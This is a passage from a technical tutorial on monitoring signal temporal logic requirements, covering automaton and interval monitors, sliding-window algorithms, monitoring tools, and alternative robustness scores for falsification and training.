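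2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite continuation.
3. Convert both automata into deterministic ones, which are in exactly one state after each sample, and run them side by side.
4. Return "violated" once no continuation can satisfy φ, "satisfied" once no continuation can satisfy ¬φ, and "undecided" otherwise.

The number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* by Mascle, Neider and colleagues. Step 1 can cause one exponential increase and step 3 another.

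Time bounds make the automaton larger still, because it has no clock and has to use its states to count samples. With one sample a second, the smallest automaton for the robot requirement has 14 states. Two are the final verdicts, and the other 12 are undecided states that record how many samples have passed and how soon the robot has to be back at 3 m. At 100 samples a second, there are 60,501 undecided states, about 5,000 times as many, because the counts for the two time bounds multiply.

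The robot requirement needs relatively few states, since meeting the earliest deadline also meets all the later ones. If the robot had to be at least 3 m away *exactly* 2 s after each close reading, the automaton would have to record which of the last 200 samples were close. It would need a state for each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, which is more than 10⁶⁰. An ordinary program can store the same information in 200 bits.

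Koll and colleagues note that signal temporal logic has no finite automaton of this kind in continuous time. Maler describes its monitors as equivalent to a kind of timed automaton, an automaton with clocks. For short bounds in a system with a fixed step, however, few alternatives are better than a finite automaton. Each sample requires one table lookup, and the memory needed is known in advance, which suits small embedded processors.

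Without time bounds, the three-verdict monitor is often uninformative. Mascle and colleagues repeated the original experiments and found that 44% of the test formulas were not monitorable, meaning the monitor cannot be relied on to reach a verdict. They replace each verdict with four, one for each of four increasingly weak versions of the requirement. For a drone that must always fly stably, the versions require it to be stable always, from some point on, again and again, and at least once. After a shaky take-off, the ordinary monitor reports only a violation, while theirs reports that the first version has failed and, once the drone steadies, that the last one holds. All the test formulas were monitorable in this sense.

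### Stopping a run early

Run A and Run B both have a final verdict at 4 s, two samples before the horizon, so the simulator can skip the samples at 5 s and 6 s. Skipping samples matters when simulation is slow. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) tested early stopping on industrial car models and an automatic grader for an online course. It saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most experiments, and the monitoring added less than 1%.

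Stopping a run once the monitor reaches a final verdict does not bias the estimated violation probability. No continuation can change that verdict, so each run contributes the same 0 or 1 as it would at full length, and the total is identical to the total from complete runs.

Stopping a run when its verdict is likely but not certain can bias the estimate. Suppose that one run in 1,000 violates the requirement, and the engineer stops a run as soon as it is at least 99% likely to pass. Every run meets that condition before its first sample, because 99.9% of runs pass. The engineer would stop them all immediately, record no violations and estimate the violation probability as zero. A stricter threshold helps only if its error rate is far below the violation probability, which the engineer does not yet know.

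An estimate based on final verdicts can still be biased if computing time determines which runs are counted. Suppose a violation usually ends a run at 4 s, while a passing run continues until 6 s. If many simulations run in parallel and the engineer counts only those that finish within an hour, violations will be overrepresented. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance and finishing all of them. When several formulas share the same runs, each run has to continue until every formula has a final verdict.

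### The sliding-window minimum

Robustness needs the smallest or largest score in a window that moves along the run. Searching every window from scratch repeats most of the work, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their samples. Lemire, in *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element*, avoids the repetition with a double-ended queue, a list that a program can shorten or extend at either end. The queue holds the positions of samples that could still be the minimum of some window. In a version for the minimum alone, x holds the scores and w is the number of samples in a window:

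```
Q = empty double-ended queue
for i = 0 to n-1:
    while Q is not empty and x[last(Q)] >= x[i]:
        remove the last entry of Q
    append i to Q
    if first(Q) <= i - w:
        remove the first entry of Q
    if i >= w - 1:
        output x[first(Q)]    # minimum of x[i-w+1] to x[i]
```

The inner loop discards earlier samples that are no smaller than the new one. The new sample will stay in the window longer than those samples, so none of them can be the only minimum again. The scores in the queue therefore rise from front to back, so the front entry is always the minimum. For a sliding maximum, the comparison in the inner loop becomes "<=".

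The robot's F[0,2] d≥3 is a sliding maximum of d−3 over three samples. On Run B the queue develops as follows:

| New sample at | d−3 | Times in the queue | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 0 | |
| 1 s | 0 | 0, 1 | |
| 2 s | −1.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 (window from 0 s) |
| 3 s | −1.8 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 (window from 1 s) |
| 4 s | −0.5 | 4 | −0.5 (window from 2 s) |
| 5 s | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 (window from 3 s) |
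| 6 s | 1 | 6 | 1 (window from 4 s) |

The total time is linear in the number of samples. A single sample can trigger many removals, but each position enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so n samples cause at most n removals. Lemire computes both the minimum and the maximum using at most three comparisons per sample, whatever the window size. The direct method needs 2w−2 comparisons per sample for a window of w samples, or 400 when w is 201. Lemire also proves that no method can guarantee fewer than two comparisons per sample if it has to return each result without delay. In his tests, the direct method was a reasonable choice for windows of fewer than 10 samples.

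One queue holds at most w positions, and Lemire's two queues together hold at most w+1. For the robot at 100 samples a second, the "eventually" needs a queue of up to 201 positions. The monitor must also keep the last 2 s of d−2, because it can score the implication at a given moment only 2 s later. The outer "always" starts only at 0 s, so a single running minimum is enough.

Alexandre Donzé, Thomas Ferrère and Oded Maler used this method in their 2013 offline algorithm for signal temporal logic. The algorithm connects samples with straight lines. Deshmukh and colleagues built on it and extended the queue to unequally spaced samples.

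"Until" also takes linear time, because φ U[0,b] ψ is equivalent to F[0,b] ψ ∧ (φ U ψ). The first part is a sliding maximum. For the second part, the monitor works backwards from the last sample. The score at each sample is the larger of two numbers: the score of ψ there, and the smaller of the score of φ there and the "until" score at the next sample. Koll and colleagues describe this backward step as a shortcut in DP-TALIRO.

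### Bounding the final score during the run

A partial run only narrows the values ρ can take, so Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval for its final value. An atom has an exact margin on a recorded sample, while on a future sample it gets the interval from its lowest to its highest possible margin, given known limits on the signal. The monitor then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For a negation, it negates both ends and swaps them.

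Suppose the distance to the obstacle always lies between 0 m and 10 m. After each sample, the interval for the robot requirement is:

| After the sample at | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | [−2, 7] | [−2, 7] |
| 1 s | [−2, 7] | [−2, 7] |
| 2 s | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| 3 s | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| 4 s | exactly +0.2 | exactly −0.5 |

After 3 s, the score can be at most 1 because the implication at 1 s already scores 1 and "always" takes the minimum. It could be as low as −2 because the robot could touch the obstacle at 4 s and stay there. The reading at 4 s then determines the score in both runs.

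If the upper end is negative, the run violates the formula, and if the lower end is positive, the run satisfies it. The verdict can become final before the exact value of ρ is known. If the reading at 4 s had been 1 m, the interval would be [−1, −0.5], so the violation would be certain, but its size would depend on whether the robot backs away in the next two seconds. An engineer who needs the exact value has to keep monitoring until the interval shrinks to a single number.

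Knowing how the system moves can help more in reaching a verdict than knowing the limits on the signal. Without any limits on d, the interval after 3 s would extend down to minus infinity, but the two scores at 4 s would not change. If the distance can change by at most 2 m/s, the robot can be no farther than 3.2 m away at 4 s, which lowers the upper end of the interval after 3 s from 1 to 0.2.

The rules from Deshmukh and colleagues return an interval that always contains the range of scores that continuations can produce. They claim the two are equal, but the interval can be wider because the rules treat each atom as if it could vary independently. For example, the true score of "d≥3 or d<3" at a future sample is |d−3|, which lies between 0 and 7, but the rules give [−3, 7]. Any verdict is still correct because the interval contains the true range, though it may come later than necessary.

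To avoid repeating work, the program attaches a double-ended queue of intervals to each subformula. A new sample changes the queues of the atoms first, and the program updates a larger subformula only if one of its parts has changed. For some unbounded formulas, the program stores a few numbers instead of queues. For example, to score G(p ∨ F q) on the recording so far, it keeps one number T. At each new sample, it replaces T with max(s_q, min(s_p, T)), where s_p and s_q are the scores of p and q at that sample.

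### After the first violation

More samples can narrow the interval but never widen it. This makes early stopping safe, but it also hides later events. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The car exceeds the limit at time 20 and is 5 over it at time 30, so the upper end of the interval falls to −5 and stays there. The car is back within the limit at time 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45, but the interval shows neither event.

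Their monitors track which moments *cause* a verdict. Once the run has violated the formula, the first monitor keeps a list of the atoms and times responsible. It marks the current moment as a cause of violation if that moment adds an entry to the list. In Run B, the reading at 4 s completes the failure to back away, so the monitor marks 4 s but not 5 s or 6 s. In the car example, it marks moments during both periods of speeding but none in between.

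The second monitor returns the amount by which the current value would have to change to make the moment a cause. For the speed limit, this is the current margin, which shrinks as the car approaches the limit and grows as it slows down. Earlier work reset the monitor after each violation, which separates the two periods but does not show the car slowing down. The ordinary interval and verdict can both be derived from the new monitors, and monitoring time did not increase much in the experiments.

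The sampling loop needs only one verdict per run, so it does not use this extra detail. The detail helps engineers diagnose a failed run or monitor a system that keeps operating after a violation.

### Predicting the verdict with a neural network

Interval monitors allow for every possible continuation, however unlikely. A neural network trained on complete runs can instead predict the usual outcome. In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) cite several networks that predict ρ from partial runs. Their own network predicts the verdict: violated, unknown or satisfied. They tested it on six bounded formulas and recordings of an agent navigating a maze.

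In an ordinary network, a failed sensor can change the output from "violated" to "satisfied" without warning. One monitor design, intended mainly to handle missing data, trains a network that then becomes a circuit of three-valued logic gates, in which "true and unknown" gives unknown but "false and unknown" gives false. If all the gates belong to a certain class, losing an input can change a verdict to "unknown" but never to its opposite. The training procedure uses as many of these gates as it can without losing much accuracy, so a particular trained circuit may contain other gates and lack this guarantee.

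This guarantee covers lost inputs but not wrong predictions. Even when every sensor works, the circuit returns only a likely verdict. It can warn an operator before a deadline passes, but using its predictions to stop runs early would bias the estimate in the way described above.

### Choosing a construction and a tool

The choice depends mainly on what the engineer needs to know and when.

| Situation | Suitable construction |
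|---|---|
| The simulator already saves complete runs | table, with sliding windows for ρ |
| Simulation is expensive and only the verdict matters | rewriting |
| The formula is fixed, its bounds span few samples, and the processor is small | automaton |
| The engineer needs ρ and wants to stop early | interval monitor |
| The system keeps running after a violation | causation monitor |

Few engineers have to program these constructions themselves. RTAMT is a library that produces online robustness monitors from signal temporal logic and can be used from Python. Breach is a MATLAB toolbox by Donzé that also searches for suitable system parameters. SENTIL is a newer open-source tool written in Rust, which adds statements about probabilities. Its developers, Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, compared it with the other two. The first comparison used recordings of 100,000 samples at a fixed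 rate:

| Formula | RTAMT (ms) | SENTIL (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| G[0,50] x>10 | 280.2 | 8.1 | 34.6 |
| F[0,50] x>10 | 426.6 | 8.2 | 52.0 |
| G[0,100] F[0,10] p | 507.6 | 8.1 | 62.7 |
| p → F[0,20] q | 728.5 | 16.4 | 44.4 |
| G[0,200](p ∧ F[5,15] q) | 941.4 | 17.1 | 55.1 |

The second comparison used signals in continuous time. RTAMT's Python version took about 2,205 ms, Breach 34 ms and SENTIL 6 ms. The C++ version of RTAMT took about 8,605 ms, but this figure is not comparable because it processed samples one at a time at a fixed rate, while the others evaluated the whole signal.

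The developers made these measurements themselves, and the paper reports them inconsistently. The table of fixed-rate results lists speed-ups over RTAMT of 35 to 63 times, but the text beside it gives 14 to 31 times for the same tests. The abstract claims improvements of 10 to 1,000 times over existing tools, while the conclusion claims 10 to 10,000 times. The text also states that the advantage grows with the complexity of the formula, but the largest speed-up is for the third of the five formulas. The measurements suggest that SENTIL is much faster than RTAMT, but independent tests are needed to establish by how much.

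For sampling-based verification, the difference in speed rarely matters. At its slowest in the fixed-rate comparison, RTAMT took about 9 microseconds per sample. At that rate, checking a robot run of 601 samples would take about 6 ms, whereas simulating one run of the fuel controller took about 2.5 s. Speed matters more on a moving vehicle. In a driving simulator that produced 500 readings a second, Quansah and Bonnah measured a median delay of 0.64 ms for SENTIL and 47 ms for RTAMT, so they had to reduce RTAMT's input to 20 readings a second.

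### Testing the monitor

A faulty monitor produces wrong ones and zeros, and the confidence interval does not show the error. The simplest test is a set of short runs whose correct results have been worked out by hand. For the robot requirement, Run A should give "satisfied" and ρ = 0.2, and Run B should give "violated" and ρ = −0.5. An online monitor should return both verdicts at 4 s. The set should also include a run in which the robot never comes close, one in which it first comes close at 4 s, and one that ends too early, which the monitor should reject.

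Random runs can test general rules without hand-calculated answers:

- The sign of ρ should match the yes-or-no verdict unless ρ is 0.
- The score of ¬φ should be the negative of the score of φ.
- The interval should never widen, and it should always contain the final score.
- The fast algorithm should agree with a slow one that searches every window directly.

Short runs with whole-number values work well here, because they often contain ties, where mistakes with "<" and "≤" appear.

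A second tool can reveal errors that the first tool's developers did not think of, such as a different reading of the formula. Quansah and Bonnah report that all the tools returned identical scores on their five fixed-rate formulas. But none of those formulas contains "until", and published definitions of this operator differ. In φ U ψ, Zhang and colleagues require φ to hold from the first moment up to but not including the moment when ψ comes true. Quansah and Bonnah include that last moment. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude both the first and the last moment in their definition but include both in their method for the unbounded operator.

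These differences can change whether a run satisfies a formula. For example, in Run A the robot is closer than 2 m at 2 s and 3 s and is 3.2 m away at 4 s. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, (d<2) U[0,2] (d≥3) holds at 2 s with a score of 0.2. Quansah and Bonnah's definition requires the robot to be closer than 2 m and at least 3 m away at the same moment, so no run can satisfy the formula, and Run A scores −1.2.

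Boundary times need separate tests. Run A is useful because the robot gets back to 3 m exactly at its deadline, so a monitor that leaves out the last sample of a window will wrongly report a violation. Rounding can cause the same error. In floating-point arithmetic, three steps of 0.1 s add up to slightly more than 0.3 s, so the third step can fall outside the interval [0,0.3]. Counting samples in whole numbers and converting the time bounds to sample counts before the run starts prevents this. Further tests should place an event one sample before each deadline, exactly on it, and one sample after it.

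## When the robustness score misleads, and other ways to compute it

The sign of ρ always matches the verdict, except that a value of zero is inconclusive. The size of ρ is less reliable, which matters most in falsification. An optimiser uses the scores of earlier runs to choose the inputs of the next one, so ρ needs to fall as runs get closer to a violation. Often it does not, because ρ is computed from minimums and maximums, each of which depends on only one of the values being compared.

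### When engine speed hides road speed

The competition's car requirement (G[0,30] ω<3000) → (G[0,4] v<35), known as AT6a, limits the car's speed v only if the engine speed ω stays low. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first 4 s. A violation requires both to be negative. Here are four invented runs:

| Peak engine speed | Peak car speed | Engine part | Speed part | ρ |
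|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 30 | 800 | 5 | 800 |
| 3,800 | 34 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| 3,790 | 10 | 790 | 25 | 790 |
| 2,950 | 30 | −50 | 5 | 5 |

In the second run the car almost reaches the forbidden speed, but ρ is the same as in the first. The third run has a lower score than either, although the car is far too slow to violate the requirement. An optimiser that follows ρ would first lower the engine speed, probably by easing off the throttle, which also slows the car. When the car's peak speed is 30, changes in v don't affect ρ until the engine's peak falls below 3,005.

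The choice of units determines which signal the robustness score hides. If the model recorded engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute, the parts in the first run would be 0.8 and 5, so ρ would be 5 and engine speed would have no effect. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem and describes it as widely recognised among falsification researchers.

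The simplest remedy is normalisation, which divides each margin by the range of its signal. This keeps the sign, and a normalised score of 0.1 still guarantees the same verdict as long as each margin is off by less than 10% of its range. But someone has to choose the ranges. Suppose an engineer assumes the engine speed goes up to 5,000 and the car's speed up to 120. The parts of the first run become 0.16 and 0.04, and the engine still determines the score. A colleague might assume 8,000 for the engine and 40 for the car, since the car cannot go much faster within 4 s. The parts are then 0.10 and 0.125, and the car's speed determines the score. Both choices are defensible, but they lead the optimiser to search in different directions.

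Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini avoid comparing the margins. They combine hill climbing, a search that improves the inputs step by step, with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and favours those that have worked well so far. They base the algorithm's rewards on a measure they call hill-climbing gain. In their experiments, the method worked well under changes of scale and outperformed a leading falsification tool.

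ForeSee, one of the competition's tools, uses a score called QB-robustness, which combines yes-or-no verdicts with ordinary robustness. The tool works down from the whole formula to a subformula and computes a numerical score for that subformula alone. It chooses the subformula using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries promising branches of a tree more often than others. For the first run in the table, it could score the car's speed at 5 and leave the engine condition to a yes-or-no check, so it would never compare 5 with 800. The score can still establish whether a run satisfies the whole requirement. Within the chosen subformula, however, the tool relies on ordinary robustness, which has the other faults described below.

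### When one moment decides the score

Even if all margins have the same unit, "always" takes the smallest and ignores the rest. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a 60 s run in which the margin of a condition drops from 3 to 1 at 48 s. In a second run, the margin also drops to about 1 at 20 s. The second run comes close to a violation twice and therefore looks like a better starting point for the search, but ρ is 1 for both. This effect, in which the lowest margin hides changes at other times, is called *masking*.

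Masking is harmless if the moment with the lowest margin is also the easiest to push below zero, but it does harm when the margin cannot drop any further at that moment and could at another. One remedy is to score each moment separately. CRLFal, new to the 2026 competition, trains a neural network to choose inputs and rewards it at every step using a causation monitor, as Khandait and colleagues describe. The other common remedy is to replace the minimum with a function that depends on all the margins.

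### Plateaus

Some atoms, such as whether a car is in fourth gear, are either true or false with no useful margin. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues give such an atom a fixed score K, positive if true and negative if false, so a run in which the gearbox nearly shifted into fourth scores the same as one in which the car stood still. If a requirement contains only atoms of this kind, ρ has the same value for every satisfying run. An optimiser then has no slope to follow and can only try inputs at random until one works.

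In one test, the search had to get the car into fourth gear within 4.5 s. It succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with ordinary robustness and in 11 of 20 with a *constant* score, which is 100 for any satisfying run and −100 for any violating one. The constant score contains no more information than the verdict, so searching with it amounts to random testing.

How an engineer writes a requirement can create a plateau in the robustness score. Test engineers at Volvo write requirements as Simulink diagrams that output 1 or 0, and Lidén Eddeland and colleagues translate these diagrams into signal temporal logic. The requirement that engine speed and car speed both stay below their limits can become (ω < limit) ∧ (v < limit), whose score varies with both signals. It can also become "the diagram's output is not 0", which is true in the same runs but has only two possible scores.

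If the atom really is discrete, the engineer can look for a continuous quantity that controls it, such as how far the car's speed is from the point where the gearbox shifts. ATheNA, another tool in the competition, lets the engineer write a separate scoring function and uses a weighted average of that function and ρ. For two of the four gear requirements, its developers gave ρ a weight of zero. For the requirement about first gear, their function steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. They found such functions by reverse-engineering the model, which takes effort and is impossible if the system's workings are unknown. A low value of such a function does not prove a violation, so the monitor still has to check each run.

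### A slope in the wrong direction

A score can also vary smoothly and lead away from the violation. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues built a small system to show this. It has two inputs, u₁ and u₂, each between 0 and 1, and the requirement is that the output y is never negative. If both inputs are at least 0.9, y is below −8. Otherwise

y = 2((u₁+1)² + (u₂+1)²).

Outside the violating corner, the output is lowest at u₁ = u₂ = 0, where it is 4, and rises to more than 14 as both inputs approach 0.9. An optimiser that reduces ρ therefore moves to the opposite corner from the violation. The search found a violation in 3 of 20 attempts with ordinary robustness and in all 20 with the constant score. Combining margins differently cannot help here, because the requirement has only one atom and its margin decreases away from the violation.

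### Soft minimum

Let x₁, …, xₘ be the margins that an "and" or "always" combines. The soft minimum replaces the smallest of them with

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·x₁) + … + e^(−k·xₘ)),

where k > 0 sets the sharpness. The largest term in the sum belongs to the smallest margin. The sum is therefore at least that term and at most m times that term, so the soft minimum lies between the true minimum and ln(m)/k below it. The soft maximum, (1/k)·ln(e^(k·x₁) + … + e^(k·xₘ)), lies between the true maximum and ln(m)/k above it.

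Both functions have a derivative everywhere, and every margin influences the result. This suits gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which changes each number in the direction that improves the score. For margins of 3, 1 and 3 with k = 1, the lowest margin has 79% of the influence. With k = 10, the lowest margin has practically all the influence, and masking returns. The soft minimum does not solve the scale problem, because with margins of 800 and 5 the larger margin's influence is again too small for a computer to represent.

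The sign of the smoothed score gives the verdict only if the score's magnitude exceeds the possible error, and the errors of nested operators add up. For the robot requirement G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3), a soft minimum combines five starting times, while soft maximums combine the three distance readings within each "eventually" window and the two sides of the implication. The smoothed score can therefore be up to ln(5)/k too low or up to ln(6)/k too high.

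| | ρ | Smoothed, k = 10 | Smoothed, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (satisfies) | +0.2 | +0.195 | **−0.17** |
| Run B (violates) | −0.5 | −0.43 | −0.38 |

With k = 1, the score indicates a violation for Run A even though the run satisfies the requirement. For a run with ρ = 0.2 and one reading a second, k above 8 rules out this error. At 100 readings a second, the soft minimum covers 401 starting times, so k has to exceed 30.

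### Averages and means

A plain average depends on every margin equally, but it can be positive even when a run violates the requirement. For example, if the margins of an "always" formula are −1, 5 and 5, the run violates the formula, but the average is 3.

Averaged scores are still useful when something else checks the verdict. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) uses one in the cost function of a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, to reduce computation. *Temporal Logic as Filtering* (Rodionova, Bartocci and colleagues, 2015) relates such scores to signal processing. If addition and multiplication replace maximum and minimum, a temporal operator becomes a filter whose shape determines how much each moment counts.

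*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) averages the robustness score over deadlines. Suppose a condition has 10 s to come true, with a margin of −1 before it does and +1 afterwards. Ordinary robustness is 1 whether this happens after 2 s or after 8 s. The positive part of the averaged score is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, because the condition meets 80% and 20% of the deadlines up to 10 s, respectively. An optimiser can therefore lower the score by delaying the event. The paper notes that the score generally takes more computation in a more expressive logic.

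*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proposes a mean that keeps the sign. It first scales all margins to lie between −1 and 1. The score of an "and" or "always" is then:

- ((1+x₁)·…·(1+xₘ))^(1/m) − 1 if all margins are positive
- the sum of the negative margins divided by m otherwise

A single negative margin makes the score negative, however large the others are. The scores for "or" and "eventually" follow by negation. The scaling needs a range for each signal, and these ranges are again difficult to guess.

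Lidén Eddeland and colleagues use an *additive* score, which stores the verdict separately from the size, so its sign is always right. If x and y are both positive, the score of their "and" is 1/(1/x + 1/y). If only one is negative, the score is that one, and if both are negative, it is their sum. For "always", the score also accounts for the time between samples, so that sampling more often does not change it.

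The table compares these scores for an "always" formula over three readings taken one second apart. The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) score uses the margins divided by 10.

| Margins | Minimum | Average | Soft minimum, k = 1 | Soft minimum, k = 10 | AGM | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
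| 9, 0.8, 9 | 0.8 | 6.27 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| −1, 5, 5 | −1 | **3** | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.03 | −1 |

Only the average has the wrong sign for the violating run. Every score except the minimum falls when a second reading drops from 3 to 1, so these scores reduce masking. But the third run comes closer to a violation than the first, and its other two margins are so large that the average, AGM, additive score and soft minimum with k = 1 all rate it as safer. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues point out this weakness in their own score.

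With the additive score, writing the same condition twice, as in p ∧ p, also halves a positive score, although the requirement has not changed. The scale problem remains. Joining two positive margins of 800 and 5 with "or" gives 805, so the smaller margin now has an effect, but a change of 10 in either margin counts the same, whatever their units. For implications, the engineer can multiply the trigger's score by a constant to encourage the search to make the trigger true first.

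These means are related through the power mean of positive margins, ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₘᵖ)/m)^(1/p). It is the ordinary average for p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. For p = −1, it is m times the additive score for readings one second apart. *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2024) uses power means and more general ones to define a family of scores with adjustable parameters.

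### A test for the sign

Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, a chapter that Springer published in 2026, give conditions under which the sign of a score can be trusted. They split each score into a positive part, which is zero unless the formula is true, and a negative part, which is zero unless it is false. For the positive part, the conditions are:

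- An atom scores zero unless its margin is positive.
- "And" and "always" score zero as soon as one of their inputs is zero. The minimum and the product meet this condition.
- "Or" and "eventually" score zero if all their inputs are zero. The maximum and the sum meet this condition.

The negative part must meet the mirror image of these conditions. The plain average fails as an "and" because, for example, the positive parts of −1, 5 and 5 are 0, 5 and 5, and their average is not zero.

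Chen and colleagues used the conditions to find an error in a *cumulative* score published by Haghighi, Mehdipour and others. That score adds up the values within the interval of an "until" or "eventually", so a run scores higher the longer it meets the condition. In their counterexample, the three readings of x are 1, 3 and −5, and the formula is ¬((x≥0) U[0,2] (x≥2)). The "until" is true, because x reaches 3 at the second reading and is not negative before then, so the whole formula is false. The cumulative score adds the negative parts at the three readings, −1, 0 and −7, to get −8, which becomes +8 after negation. The positive part of the "until" contributes −1 after negation, so the false formula scores +7.

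The proposed repair takes the largest of the three negative parts instead of their sum. The largest part is 0, and the formula then scores −1, which has the right sign. The original authors did not answer Chen and colleagues' technical questions about the error, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

Smoothing introduces a separate error. The smooth version of the cumulative score computes the positive part of a margin x as the soft maximum of x and 0, which is positive for every x. With k = 10, a margin of −0.1 gets a positive part of 0.03 instead of 0. Chen and colleagues attribute this error to the soft minimum, but by their own formulas it comes from the soft maximum.

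A score can be smooth and still have the right sign. Chen and colleagues replace the positive part with x·e^(−1/x) for x > 0 and 0 otherwise, which has no kink at zero, and they use products for "and" and sums for "or". However, the products can overflow, as happened in their tests. The product of 401 margins of 9 is about 10³⁸², whereas ordinary floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁰⁸.

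### GradSTL

Code that differentiates through nested temporal operators is easy to get wrong. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) therefore defined a differentiable score in Isabelle, a proof checker, and generated the executable code from that definition. The score uses the soft minimum and maximum, with smoothing parameter γ = 1/k. It covers all temporal operators, including nested ones, and works on irregularly sampled recordings.

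They proved that, for any γ > 0, the function meant to compute the derivative of the score does so correctly. They also proved a theorem about the score's sign, but it is weaker because it concerns only the limit as γ goes to 0. At the values of γ used in training, the verified code can still give a satisfying run a negative score, as it does for Run A in the table. Setting γ to 0 turns the smoothing off, so the same code can check the final result.

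The size of a GradSTL score can also mislead. To decide whether a sample lies within a time interval, GradSTL compares the margins with the time left until the interval starts or the time since it started. Suppose G[2,4] p has margins of −3 m at 0 s and 1 s, which are outside the interval, and 10 m at 2, 3 and 4 s. Ordinary robustness is 10. By the published definition, GradSTL returns 1 even without smoothing, because the sample at 1 s is one second before the interval. The sign is still right, but the minimum mixes seconds and metres, which is the scale problem again.

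In the case study, a medical robot has 50 s to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bedside and return to its dock. It must spend 5 s at the cabinet and 5 s at the bedside, avoid the furniture and keep to a speed limit. The initial path was a series of straight lines, some of which passed through obstacles. After 500 rounds of gradient descent on 50 irregularly spaced points, the path met the requirement. This shows that the derivatives work on a complicated formula, but not that a neural controller would follow such a path, since the procedure adjusted the points of the path directly.

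### Comparisons on the same benchmarks

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared ordinary robustness, the additive score and the constant score with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many of 20 attempts found a violation.

| Requirement | Ordinary ρ | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed reaches 2,000 within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Engine speed stays below 3,500 in fourth gear at a throttle of 45 to 50 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
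| Five conditions on gears in different time windows | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| After each gear change, the car stays in that gear for 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Air-fuel ratio stays within 17% of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Signal converter stays within limits, inputs up to ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| The same converter, inputs up to ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

With 20 attempts, 9 against 7 could easily be chance, but 19 against 0 could not. The additive score did well when the search had to make progress on several conditions at once. For the signal converter, widening the input range reversed the ranking of all three scores even though the system and the requirement stayed the same, so the formula alone is a poor guide to which score will work best.

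Chen and colleagues tested 11 scores on five other problems. On four of them, ordinary robustness and the additive score took the same number of simulations to find a violation, between 26 and 65 depending on the problem, while the constant score took between 63 and 205. The smooth cumulative score never led to a violation, because it stayed positive throughout. A score that uses the minimum for every operator, including "or", has the right sign but could not guide the search because it stayed at zero.

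They also repeated part of an earlier comparison on the competition's car model, with 10 attempts per requirement and at most 300 simulations per attempt. On AT6a, successful searches took 21 simulations on average with the additive score, 56 with ordinary robustness and 88 with the constant score. On three of the four gear requirements, searches took fewer simulations with the constant score than with ordinary robustness, for example 8 against 34 for first gear. This fits the plateau explanation. With a new score that uses minimums for "and" and sums for "or", 89 of 90 attempts succeeded, compared with 87 for ordinary robustness, which is too small a difference to favour either.

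### Choosing a score for each purpose

For a verdict, the monitor should evaluate the formula as true or false, or use the sign of ordinary ρ when ρ is not zero. A smoothed or averaged score should not replace this check.

For *estimation*, each run should contribute its verdict. If the method also uses the size of the score, ordinary ρ is the safest choice because its size has a proven meaning. The reported result should include the units or the normalisation ranges.

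For a *search*, any score that leads to violations is acceptable, even one with the wrong sign, as long as the monitor checks every run. Ordinary ρ with normalised margins is a reasonable start. The additive score is worth trying when the requirement joins many conditions, and scoring one subformula at a time is worth trying when the units differ widely. Both groups of researchers conclude that no score is best everywhere, and Chen and colleagues advise trying several. Every comparison should include the constant score, because if a search does no better with a robustness score than with a constant one, the robustness score isn't helping.

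Training by gradient descent needs derivatives, which a soft minimum provides. k can start small, so that many moments influence the result, and be raised later. Over long runs, however, the gradients can vanish or explode, according to *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026). In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards, standard algorithms expect a reward that depends only on the current state, but ρ depends on the whole history of a run.

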